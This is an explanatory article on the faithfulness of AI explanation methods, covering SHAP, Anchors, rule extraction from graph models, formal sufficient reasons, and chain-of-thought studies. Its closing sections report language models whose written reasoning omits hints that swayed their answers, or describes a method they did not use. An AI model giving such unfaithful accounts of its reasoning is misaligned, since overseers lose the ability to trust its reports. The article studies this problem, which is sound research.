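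SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), divides credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the parts of the input one at a time and noting how much each changes the output. A part's credit is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, n is the number of parts, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are known. The credits always add up to the actual output minus the output when no parts are known.

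Calculating v(S) requires deciding what "not known" means. In one of the 480 scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian, with "stop" coded as 1, filling in an unknown light at random from all scenes gives the red light a credit of 0.5 and the pedestrian 0. Filling it in from scenes that also have a pedestrian gives the red light 0.27 and the pedestrian 0.23, because a pedestrian makes a red light 96% likely. The pedestrian then gets nearly half the credit, even though the network ignores pedestrians.

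Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an if-then rule instead of scores. It searches for conditions that hold for the input and keep the network's answer the same when everything else varies. A rule's precision is the share of variations that get the same answer, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions. Anchors adds conditions one at a time, keeps the most promising candidates, and samples variations until the precision very probably exceeds a target, often 95%. It then selects the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass.

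A rule's precision also depends on how the program generates variations. If it samples from the 1,000 scenes, "if there is a pedestrian, stop" has a precision of 480/500, or 96%, and passes. If it varies the light independently of the pedestrian, precision falls to about 50%. The program only estimates precision, whereas some other methods prove that certain inputs determine the answer.

### When attributions disagree

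Different attribution methods can rank the same inputs in different orders. Suppose a network gives "stop" a score of 0.05 for an empty road. It adds 0.7 if it detects a red light or the brake lights of the car in front (or both), and 0.2 if it detects a pedestrian. A scene with all three gets 0.95.

| Method | Red light | Brake lights | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering one part at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
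| LIME, counting only the closest versions | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| LIME, counting all versions equally | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Half of these results rank the pedestrian first and half rank it last, although every calculation is correct. Covering only the red light changes nothing, because the brake lights still contribute the full 0.7. SHAP also includes cases in which the brake lights are missing, so it splits the 0.7 between the red light and the brake lights. LIME can give either result, depending on a setting that users often leave at its default.

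Such disagreements are common. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that widely used attribution methods often disagreed about which features mattered most and in what order. Choosing the method that best matches expectations would select for plausible explanations, which may not be faithful. Measuring faithfulness may not settle the matter either, since Shanklin and colleagues proved that such measures can contradict one another. It is more useful to first decide which question to ask. An engineer who wants to know whether the car would still stop if the traffic light failed should cover the light, and one who suspects that the brake lights are a backup cue should cover both the traffic light and the brake lights.

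### Rules from knowledge-graph models

Knowledge graphs store facts as links between entities, such as "Alice had contact with Bob". Most are incomplete, so researchers train models to predict the missing facts. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017) introduced Neural-LP, which learns numerical weights for possible rules and then displays the result as logical rules. Its successor, *DRUM* (2019), reported that human annotators found its rules more accurate than Neural-LP's. The annotators didn't know which system had produced each rule, but they judged whether the rules were true, not whether the model followed them. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022) pointed out that researchers often claimed without justification that extracted rules "explain" a model.

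Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) examined this claim in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, using two definitions. Rules are sound if, on any dataset, the model predicts everything they derive, and complete if they derive everything the model predicts. Wang and colleagues call rules with both properties faithful. Faithfulness is much stronger than high fidelity on a test sample because it covers every possible input, but it still concerns what the model derives and not the steps it takes.

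They showed that DRUM, like Neural-LP, relies on counting. For each possible fact, it calculates

score = Σ (weight of rule) × (number of ways the rule's conditions are met)

and predicts the fact if the score exceeds a threshold. In one of their examples, the rule "x has flu if x had contact with someone who has flu" has weight 1 and the threshold is 1.5. The model predicts flu for Alice only if she had contact with at least two people who have it.

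The usual extraction method lists every rule whose weight is above a cutoff. With a cutoff below 1, it lists the flu rule, which is unsound because it derives flu from a single contact. With a cutoff of 1.5, it lists nothing, so the prediction has no explanation. In general, setting the cutoff equal to the model's threshold guarantees soundness but not completeness. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues measured this incompleteness on 12 datasets with four thresholds each. The sound rules derived at most 6.25% of the facts that DRUM predicted, and none in five of the 48 settings.

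Rules with counting conditions can solve the problem, for example "x has flu if x had contact with two different people who have flu". But listing every such rule can take far too long. MMDRUM, a restricted model, avoids this by using the single best match instead of adding matches up. A sound and complete set of rules could be extracted from it in under three minutes. The restriction raised the F1 score from 89.4 to 93.1 on family relationships, but lowered it from 75.6 to 61.8 on one dataset of word relations and from 85.4 to 31.9 on one dataset of facts from the web.

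Improving the extraction without restricting the model is difficult. *GLIDR* (2025) tried several extraction heuristics on a more expressive rule learner and found that none worked best for all rules. One extracted rule for "niece" was a compromise between a rule for uncles and a rule for aunts.

### Graph networks with provable rules

A graph neural network gives each entity a list of numbers and updates it layer by layer, using the numbers of neighbouring entities. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends work on networks whose weights are never negative. The networks in the paper are monotonic, meaning that adding a fact to the graph can never lower a score.

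If a network is monotonic, a program can check a rule for all graphs at once. To check "if x plays for y, then y has member x", the program runs the network on a tiny graph that contains only "a plays for b", and again on one where a and b are the same entity. If the network predicts the conclusion both times, it will do so in every graph that meets the rule's condition, because every such graph contains one of the tiny graphs and adding facts cannot remove the prediction.

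If each layer also uses only the largest value among an entity's neighbours, a limited number of neighbours can account for any prediction. Morris and colleagues prove that a finite set of rules then makes the same predictions as the network on every graph. These rules can therefore be used to work out what the network would predict if the facts were different. In their experiments, the restriction either lowered performance slightly or improved it. However, *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) notes that popular graph networks are not monotonic, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

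Networks that average over neighbours are harder to describe. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, prove that some of them have no equivalent set of rules in ordinary first-order logic, which cannot express conditions like "at least half of the neighbours". Morris and Horrocks can still construct a sound rule for any single prediction by describing the entity's surroundings in detail. On a dataset about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average, though much simpler rules were enough for all except 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

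Some of the simple rules were absurd. One network had learned that everything is a publication, although such networks had an average F1 score of 91.9% on that dataset. On another dataset, the networks had an average of 29 rules that predicted a relation with no conditions. These rules would have failed an evaluation based on plausibility, but they describe the networks correctly and reveal faults that the test scores did not.

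Morris and Horrocks also trained networks on data they knew to follow symmetry rules, such as "if x is related to y, then y is related to x". The networks scored 100% on the test set, yet almost no simple rules were sound for them. A network can therefore match a rule on every test case without following it in general.

### Guiding the network towards better rules

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Graph Neural Networks for Explainable Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, asked whether extracted rules accurately describe the world. They measured this by standard confidence, which is the share of cases meeting a rule's conditions for which the graph also contains its conclusion. If 100 pairs of entities meet the conditions and the graph contains the conclusion for 40 of them, the confidence is 0.4. Rules from four earlier systems generally had low confidence on eight benchmarks. For example,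 one graph network produced the rule that if one team plays against another, the two names refer to the same team.

A rule with low confidence can still describe the model accurately. Two of the four systems, including the one behind the team rule, came with proofs that their rules matched their predictions, so their bad rules accurately described faulty patterns in the models' predictions. Confidence can also be too low when the graph is incomplete, because a true conclusion missing from the graph counts against the rule.

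Wang, Ma and colleagues then built a graph network in which particular weights correspond to particular rules. If a rule has a confidence of 0.8 in the data, training penalises the network when the matching weight is below 0.8. After training, a program extracts a rule wherever the weights are large enough. In most cases, more than 90% of the extracted rules had a confidence of at least 0.4, although this counts only the 500 most confident rules when more were extracted.

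This method is both rule-guided and post-inference. The sentiment and path-finding networks described earlier kept little of their rules once the correction was gone, but this network stores the rules directly in its weights. Many of the extracted rules were ones the researchers had put in, which shows that the guidance worked but makes high confidence less surprising. The proof covers only soundness, so the network can predict facts that none of its rules explain.

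Guidance had little effect on performance. On the four versions of one benchmark, F1 scores changed as follows.

| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rules | 88.6 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Simple rules in layer 1, longer rules in layer 2 | 90.1 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| All rules in both layers | 83.4 | 90.9 | 93.1 | 93.0 |

An earlier monotonic network scored between 49 and 58 on the same benchmark. The new network scored at least 88.6 without any rules, so its design accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

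### Rebuilding part of a graph network from rules

Other researchers extract rules from graph networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. In *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, Lu, Mills and colleagues (2026) describe TreeX, which keeps most of the trained network but replaces the step that combines the parts of a graph into one list of numbers. TreeX instead uses weighted rules about which patterns are present or absent, and fits the weights to reproduce the network's raw scores. The table below shows how often four methods gave the same answer as the original network.

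| Method | Synthetic shapes | Mutagenic molecules | Anti-cancer screening (NCI1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | 31.1% | 39.0% | 9.6% |
| GraphTrail | 79.8% | 65.9% | 60.0% |
| LogicXGNN | 82.7% | 81.4% | 73.8% |
| TreeX | 89.0% | 80.4% | 74.2% |

Even the best methods disagree with the network on about one molecule in five in one dataset and one in four in the other. Lu and colleagues also removed individual rules and found that the score of the predicted class fell, which they present as evidence that the rules are functional units and not just descriptions. But because they removed the rules from the rebuilt version rather than the original network, the experiment shows only that TreeX uses its rules.

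### Forecasting without the mechanism

A surrogate can be useful even if it is wrong about the mechanism. In the 1,000 driving scenes, the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian" predicts 500 stops, the same number the network makes, and matches the network's decision in 96% of scenes. This would be enough for estimating brake wear. A full account of the network's arithmetic would be more accurate but much harder to use.

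This defence works only while new scenes resemble the old ones. In a town where red lights and pedestrians coincide in only 70% of scenes, the surrogate's fidelity falls to 70%, while "stop if there is a red light" still matches the network every time. The surrogate also cannot predict the effect of changing only the light or only the pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is green, the surrogate predicts that the car will stop, but the car drives on.

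Cynthia Rudin made a more basic objection in 2019. She argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. If a few rules predict well enough for people to rely on them, developers could use those rules to make the decisions directly. Alsowail and colleagues do this by compiling their four tumour rules into a new classifier that can predict only through them. The rules explain each of the new classifier's diagnoses because they produce it, but the classifier loses two percentage points of accuracy.

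That loss of accuracy can be much larger, as MMDRUM's drop from 85.4 to 31.9 shows. Developers will then often keep the more accurate model and use a surrogate to predict its behaviour. They should report which inputs the fidelity figure covers and test the surrogate separately on cases where the likely causes of a prediction don't occur together.

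## Proving which inputs were sufficient

A fidelity score covers only the inputs that someone tested. In the 1,000 driving scenes, the surrogate "stop if there is a pedestrian" matched the network 96% of the time, although the network ignored pedestrians. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once, can search every possible input for an exception and either return one or prove that none exists. For this network, it would return a scene in which the network drives on with a pedestrian in the road.

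Anchors only estimates from samples whether its conditions guarantee the prediction. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked its output with a solver in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025). The pixels Anchors selected guaranteed the prediction for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of photographs of everyday objects. The test was lenient, since the remaining pixels could change by at most 1% of their range.

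### What counts as a sufficient reason

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of input values that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. It must also be minimal, so that dropping any value from it would lose the guarantee. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, write the guarantee as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

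for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

Here v is the input to explain, κ is the network, c is its answer for v, and S is the set of input features in the reason. Unlike a hard constraint, which guarantees that every output obeys a rule, a sufficient reason guarantees that κ answers c for every input that has the same values as v for the features in S.

Suppose a driving model stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the scene contains both. "Red light" and "pedestrian" are each a sufficient reason for stopping, because either one guarantees that the model stops. The two together don't count as a sufficient reason, because either could be dropped and the other would still guarantee the stop. If the scene had only a red light, "red light" would be the only sufficient reason. With neither present, the only sufficient reason for "go" would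 be the absence of both.

A minimal reason can be longer than the shortest one. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give an example in which the second and third inputs together form a minimal reason, although the first input is sufficient by itself. Finding the shortest reason usually takes too much computation, so most methods find a minimal one instead.

### Freeing one input at a time

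The standard algorithm works as follows:

1. Fix every input at its actual value.
2. Free one input, so that it can take any value, and ask the solver whether the prediction can now change.
3. If it can't, leave that input free. If it can, fix the input again and keep it in the reason.
4. Move on to the next input, leaving the ones already freed as they are.

In the driving scene with both a red light and a pedestrian, the algorithm might free the red light first. The pedestrian still makes the model stop, so the light stays free. When the algorithm also frees the pedestrian, the solver finds a case with an empty road where the model doesn't stop. The algorithm therefore fixes the pedestrian again, and the result is "pedestrian". If the algorithm frees the pedestrian first, the result is "red light".

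Before the solver can answer, a program has to translate the network into a formula. Each weighted sum becomes an equation. Each ReLU, a unit that outputs its sum if positive and zero otherwise, becomes an "if, then, else". Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden units:

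h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The answer is class 1 if h₁ is at least 4h₂, and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the answer is class 1. The algorithm then runs like this:

| Step | Still fixed | Can the answer change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free x₁ | x₂ = 1, x₃ = 3 | No, because h₂ is always 0 | x₁ stays free |
| Free x₂ | x₃ = 3 | Yes, at (0, 4, 3), where h₁ = 3 and 4h₂ = 4 | x₂ goes back |
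| Free x₃ | x₂ = 1 | Yes, at (0, 1, 0), where h₁ = 0 and 4h₂ = 4 | x₃ goes back |

The reason is x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3. Other orders give x₁ and x₂, or x₁ and x₃, so any two of the three values are sufficient.

With two hidden units, the solver has to check at most four combinations of "on" and "off". Each additional unit can double that number, so a single query can take time exponential in the number of units in the worst case. The algorithm also runs one query per input, or 784 for a small image of a digit.

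### How far the proofs scale

According to *VeriX* (2022), earlier formal explanation methods worked only on very simple neural networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units. Most later methods simplify the problem by letting each freed pixel vary only slightly from its actual value, often by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bassan and colleagues also shrink the network. Their program merges units that behave alike and calculates a range that must contain the original network's output. Any set of pixels that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the result for the small network is inconclusive, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again. The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 units each.

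| Images | Average time, original network | Average time, merged network | Average reason at the time limit, merged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 208 s | 122 s | 204 of 784 pixels (100 s) |
| Everyday objects | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 308 of 1,024 pixels (1,000 s) |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 231 of 1,024 pixels (10,000 s) |

Even with merging, explaining a traffic sign image took almost three hours. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its answers were usually wrong by this standard.

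Freeing many inputs at once can also save time. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test half of the remaining inputs together and split them further only if the prediction can change. They reported time savings of up to 90% on digits. A program can't test inputs separately and then free all that passed, because the red light and the pedestrian would both pass.

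Boumazouza and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the joint effect of freeing a group of pixels. For each rival answer, they add up the most that each freed pixel could contribute to its score. If no rival could overtake the current answer even with that total added, the program frees the whole group. On a traffic-sign network with about 1,100 hidden units, their method took 7 seconds and left 322 inputs in the reason, compared with 185 seconds and 338 inputs for the method of Wu and colleagues. On another traffic-sign network, their method was faster but gave longer reasons.

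The experiments also included a deeper network with two residual blocks, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. The main search took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. The full procedure freed an average of 241 of the 1,024 pixels, so about three quarters of the image remained in the "reason".

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) studies networks with up to hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. At that size the solver often times out, and the standard algorithm then keeps the input in the reason even though it may be irrelevant. For one digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the reason covered too much of the image to be meaningful. De Palma and colleagues therefore separate inputs for which the solver found that the answer could change from those for which it reached no conclusion. For that digit, the first group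 was small and suggested a recognisable way to turn it into another digit.

Kolárik and colleagues speed up the solver by using the "on" or "off" state that each hidden unit had for the actual input. In one version, the solver tries those states first. In another, it considers only inputs that produce the same states, and this condition is added to the explanation. In their small network, h₁ was on and h₂ was off, which requires 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. These two conditions guarantee class 1. They also cover inputs such as (2, 4, 2), which has no value in common with (1, 1, 3), and describe a relationship between x₁, x₂ and x₃ that no list of fixed values could express.

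With limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation, the direct translation never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new versions produced explanations for networks with up to 14 layers of 50 units, although some deeper networks still timed out, and many more did with 200 units per layer. The explanations describe guaranteed regions of inputs rather than minimal sets. Some take up hundreds of megabytes, though Kolárik and colleagues say other programs can turn them into pictures within seconds.

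### Networks joined to a symbolic reasoner

Systems such as DeepProbLog, in which a network supplies concepts to a logic program, are easier to explain in this way because the work can be divided. Paul and colleagues first find a sufficient reason for the program's decision in terms of the concepts, then use a solver to explain only the concepts in that reason.

One of their systems reads two handwritten binary numbers and decides whether the first is greater. For 000 and 101, the leading digits are enough to show that the first number isn't greater, because a three-digit binary number starting with 0 is at most 3 and one starting with 1 is at least 4. The solver can ignore the other four images and look for sufficient pixels in the images of the leading digits.

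Another system finds the shortest path across a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding ghosts. A network with one layer of 128 units identifies the content of each cell, and a program calculates the path. On average, fewer than five of the 25 cells mattered, and the full explanation contained 1,617 of 10,000 pixels. The explanation took about eight minutes to compute and held for all possible values of the other pixels, not just small changes. The purely neural networks that Paul and colleagues built for the same tasks were too large for the solver. SHAP, applied to the whole system as a black box, took almost 21 hours and selected pixels from all 25 cells.

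Paul and colleagues prove that the combined explanation is minimal if the network processes each part of the input separately. A driving network usually detects red lights and pedestrians in the same image, so the two-step method would still give a sufficient set of pixels, but perhaps not a minimal one. The method could also expose a reasoning shortcut. If the "red light" detector responded only to the brake lights of the car in front, the explanation would consist of brake-light pixels.

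### Impossible inputs and rival reasons

*VeriX* argues that a guarantee over every possible input is neither necessary nor realistic. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise that no camera would record, yet one such image is enough to force a pixel into the reason. This makes reasons longer than they need to be for images of real roads.

Limiting how much each pixel can change excludes most of these images, but the result depends heavily on the limit. In the digit experiments of Bassan and colleagues, raising the limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average reason from 59 to 219 pixels. A tight limit also rules out the changes that matter most to an engineer. If each pixel can change by only 1%, the red light can't go out, so the proof doesn't establish whether the car would stop without it. If no change that small alters the network's prediction, the algorithm can free every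 pixel and the reason is empty.

Users can instead exclude impossible inputs explicitly. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that accepts background knowledge as linear constraints, so a user could write "red + green ≤ 1" to rule out a light that is both colours. But the tool analyses decision trees, so its conclusions apply to a neural network only as far as a surrogate tree matches the network's predictions.

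Competing reasons are harder to deal with, because the order in which inputs are freed determines which reason is found. When Bassan and colleagues freed the pixels with the least influence first, reasons averaged 153 pixels, compared with 231 when they went through the image in order. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, since choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter. Paul and colleagues note that starting at the top left leaves most of the reason near the bottom of the image. They freed dark pixels and those near the edges first, partly because the results looked better. That choice was based on plausibility, since the solver would have proved the less attractive reasons just as rigorously. Listing every minimal reason would avoid the choice, but there can be exponentially many.

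In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) acknowledge that proved explanations can be overly complex. They propose simplifying them by grouping inputs into bundles and approximating the shortest explanation. In a driving image, one bundle could contain all the pixels of the traffic light.

The main practical obstacle is still the amount of computation that large models require. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports software that calculates guaranteed output ranges for networks with up to 13.6 million neurons. But such ranges are useful for explanation only if they are narrow, and they tend to widen with depth. On the network with residual blocks, a single round of Boumazouza and colleagues' method freed fewer than six of 1,024 pixels, and only repeated tightening freed more. None of these experiments included explanations of a large language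 model.

### Different computations with the same reasons

Sufficient reasons do not show how a network computes its output, because their definition depends only on which inputs lead to which outputs. Faster solvers would not remove this limit. Suppose one driving network checks for a red light and looks for pedestrians only if it finds none, while another always combines the evidence for both. If the two networks stop in exactly the same scenes, they have the same sufficient reasons.

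In a scene with a red light and a pedestrian, the first network stops without checking for the pedestrian. "Pedestrian" is still a sufficient reason for its decision, and the proof is correct. An engineer who reads the proof can be certain that the car would also have stopped if the light had been green, but would be wrong to conclude that it stopped because of the pedestrian.

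## Reconstructing the reasoning in words or paths

A sufficient reason lists input values, but someone who asks why a car stopped usually wants steps: the light turned red, the car could still stop before the line, so it braked. Several methods produce accounts like this, either as text or as a path through a graph of facts. Some build the account only after the model has answered. Researchers were already defending this approach when many AI programs ran on handwritten rules.

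### When an exact trace explains too little

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics by chaining together hundreds of if-then rules. A doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion or why it needed a test result, and the program displayed the rules involved. This explanation was faithful because the displayed rules were the ones that produced the answer.

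A trace of the rules a system applied could still leave the doctor without a reason. In 1983, William Clancey gave the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently stain developing teeth, but this reason was not in the rule, so it did not appear in the trace.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that such traces suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They proposed treating explanation as a separate problem, which another program solves with its own knowledge. That program starts from the conclusion and builds an argument for it, which need not follow the system's original steps. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied the idea to manufacturing. Their tool explained each plan using a formal and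 an informal knowledge base, without relying on the trace of the program that made the plan.

The fact that tetracycline can stain children's developing teeth justifies MYCIN's rule against giving them the drug. A doctor deciding whether to withhold tetracycline learns more from that fact than from the rule, but MYCIN never used it. An engineer can compare a reconstructed explanation with an expert system's original trace, but a neural network leaves no readable trace, so researchers have to test a reconstruction in other ways.

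### Paths found after the prediction

Many models that fill gaps in knowledge graphs represent every entity and relation as a list of numbers called an embedding. TransE, one of the simplest, scores a possible fact by adding the relation's embedding to the first entity's and measuring how close the result is to the second entity's. The calculation uses only these three embeddings and doesn't follow any chain of facts. A post-inference method can then search the graph for a chain that connects the two entities and present it as the reason for the prediction.

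*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) gives an example from chemistry. A model predicts that a certain material was made with the solvent dichloromethane. The graph contains a path from that material to a paper that reports it, from the paper to another material, and from there to dichloromethane. A chemist would find this reasonable, since a team may well use the same solvent for related materials. But the path is weak evidence of how the model reached its prediction, because a large graph can contain thousands of paths between two entities.

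Their method, eXpath, narrows the search in four steps:

1. It finds paths of up to three links between the two entities.
2. It keeps only the sequence of relation types in each path, so that many individual paths become one pattern.
3. It turns the relevant patterns into rules and keeps those that hold with high confidence across the graph. It also adds rules about single properties of the two entities.
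4. It scores each candidate fact by the number and confidence of the rules it belongs to, and selects the highest-scoring facts as the explanation.

To test the selected facts, Sun and colleagues delete them from the training data, train the model again, and check whether it now ranks the right answer lower. They measure this with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1/rank:

drop = 1 − (MRR after deletion / MRR before deletion)

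Suppose the model originally ranks dichloromethane first among possible solvents for the material, and the material first among possible materials for the solvent, giving an MRR of 1. If the ranks fall to fourth and second after retraining, the MRR is (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.375, a drop of 0.625. Sun and colleagues report that eXpath's explanations were about 20% better than those of the best existing method on two main metrics, and took 61% less time.

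Deleting facts is a much better test than asking whether a path looks convincing, but it tests the individual facts rather than the path they form. The link between the material and the paper affects the material's embedding during training, and might do so even if the path ended there. Sun and colleagues avoid deleting whole paths because such large changes to the graph are hard to interpret. A more direct test of the example would delete only the middle link, between the paper and the other material. This would break the path but keep every fact about the original material and the solvent.

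### Walking the path to make the prediction

Other models can't make a prediction without a path. Xian, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graph for Multi-stage Explainable Recommendation*, compare the two designs on product recommendations. HeteroEmbed ranks products by their embeddings and looks for a path afterwards. PGPR starts at the customer, moves through the graph link by link, and recommends the product where it stops. Their own system, NSER, first decides which sequences of relation types to follow and how many paths of each to take, then fills in the products and other entities.

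The table gives recall, the share of the right products that appeared among the top ten recommendations.

| Method | CDs and vinyl | Clothing | Mobile phones | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeteroEmbed (path found afterwards) | 7.9% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| PGPR (path leads to the product) | 7.6% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| NSER (path leads to the product) | 9.4% | 6.3% | 11.1% | 10.9% |

Producing paths lowered PGPR's accuracy on all four datasets, but not NSER's. NSER learned partly from HeteroEmbed's rankings, although on the mobile phone data it did better than HeteroEmbed even without them.

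Xian and colleagues write that explanations of this kind "fully match the actual decision making". This is correct for the route, since NSER can't recommend a product that no path reaches, but less accurate for the choice made at each step. NSER picks the next entity by comparing the candidates with a target embedding, which it calculates from the customer and the relation types followed so far. The entities already visited limit the candidates but don't affect the target. If a path leads through a particular phone to a phone case, the phone made the case reachable, but NSER would have used the same target to choose a case if the path had gone through a different phone.

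### Predicting first or explaining first

An explanation written as a sentence can also come before or after the prediction. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues collected human-written explanations for a large set of sentence pairs. Each explained why one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "a man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "a man is performing". They trained one network to predict the relationship and then explain it. In another design, one network wrote the explanation first, and a separate network predicted the relationship from the explanation alone.

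An explanation written after the prediction can't have influenced it. When the explanation comes first and is the predictor's only input, the prediction has to be based on that text. The text could still become a code for a decision already made. For example, if explanations of contradictions often contain "cannot", the predictor can learn to rely on that word and ignore the rest. SELOR's training largely prevents the text from becoming such a code.

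### Two routes from question to answer

A chain of thought also comes before the answer, but language models don't normally hide the question from the part that answers. Each new token can depend on everything before it, including the question. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the process as

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Here Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer. The last term contains Q as well as R, so the answer can depend directly on the question and bypass the reasoning. SELOR's design rules this out.

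Suppose someone asks a model whether a car travelling at 14 metres per second, with brakes that slow it at 7 metres per second squared, can stop within 12 metres. The model writes that the car needs 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres and answers "no". The text would be the same whether the model used this calculation to reach its answer or got "no" directly from the numbers in the question, in which case it would have given the same answer without the calculation.

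Researchers can find out by editing the text. If they replace the calculation with dots and the answer is still "no", the model didn't need the calculation. If they change "14 metres" to "10 metres" and the answer becomes "yes", the text can change the answer, which can be true even of a model that didn't need the calculation.

Ordinary training doesn't determine whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, point out that it rewards correct final answers either way. Ignoring the written reasoning can even make a model more accurate. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, consider a model that had good grounds for its first answer but makes a mistake halfway through its reasoning. It will be right more often if it returns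 to its first answer, although the written reasoning then no longer supports that answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had very probably caused the change. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%, and in many settings the rate was below 20%.

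A model that leaves out the hint may still have carried out some of the steps it describes. But the hint changed the answer, so a reader who relied on the text would miss the main cause. These two models are more than a year old, and the rates may differ for current ones.

Other experiments found the same pattern without an explicit hint. According to Cox and colleagues, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", which should normally have opposite answers. The models sometimes leaned towards the same answer for both and wrote a justification each time.

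### Carrying the one

A model can also describe a method it didn't use. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network and traced which components influenced the result. One group of components estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

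People explain addition by carrying the one, so the model had plenty of text to learn that description from. It learned how to add in a different way, by being trained to predict correct results. The description is a valid method, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong with it. The evidence that the model doesn't add this way comes from an approximation of the network, which could be wrong in places, but the two parallel calculations are difficult to reconcile with a single procedure of carrying digits.

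### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox and colleagues looked for the final answer inside the network before the model had written any reasoning. They used five language models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The experiment had these steps:

1. They recorded the network's internal values at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning.
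2. They averaged these values over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, w, that points from "no" to "yes".
3. For new questions, they predicted the answer from how closely the internal values lined up with w.
4. They then added or subtracted multiples of w while the model was writing, to see whether its answer changed.

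The table gives averages over the five models. The last column is the probability that a question the model ends up answering "yes" scores higher in step 3 than one it answers "no", so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer readable in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
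| Judging sentences about sports | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.91 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.75 |

For anachronisms and social behaviour, the researchers could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance, and the written reasoning hardly improved it. The prediction was weakest for logical deduction, where the models seem to have worked out more of the answer while writing.

Replacing the reasoning with dots also left most answers unchanged. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, it changed at most 20% of a sample of correct answers. Wrong reasoning had more effect. It changed over half of the answers about anachronisms for every model, even though these models didn't need the reasoning to spot an anachronism.

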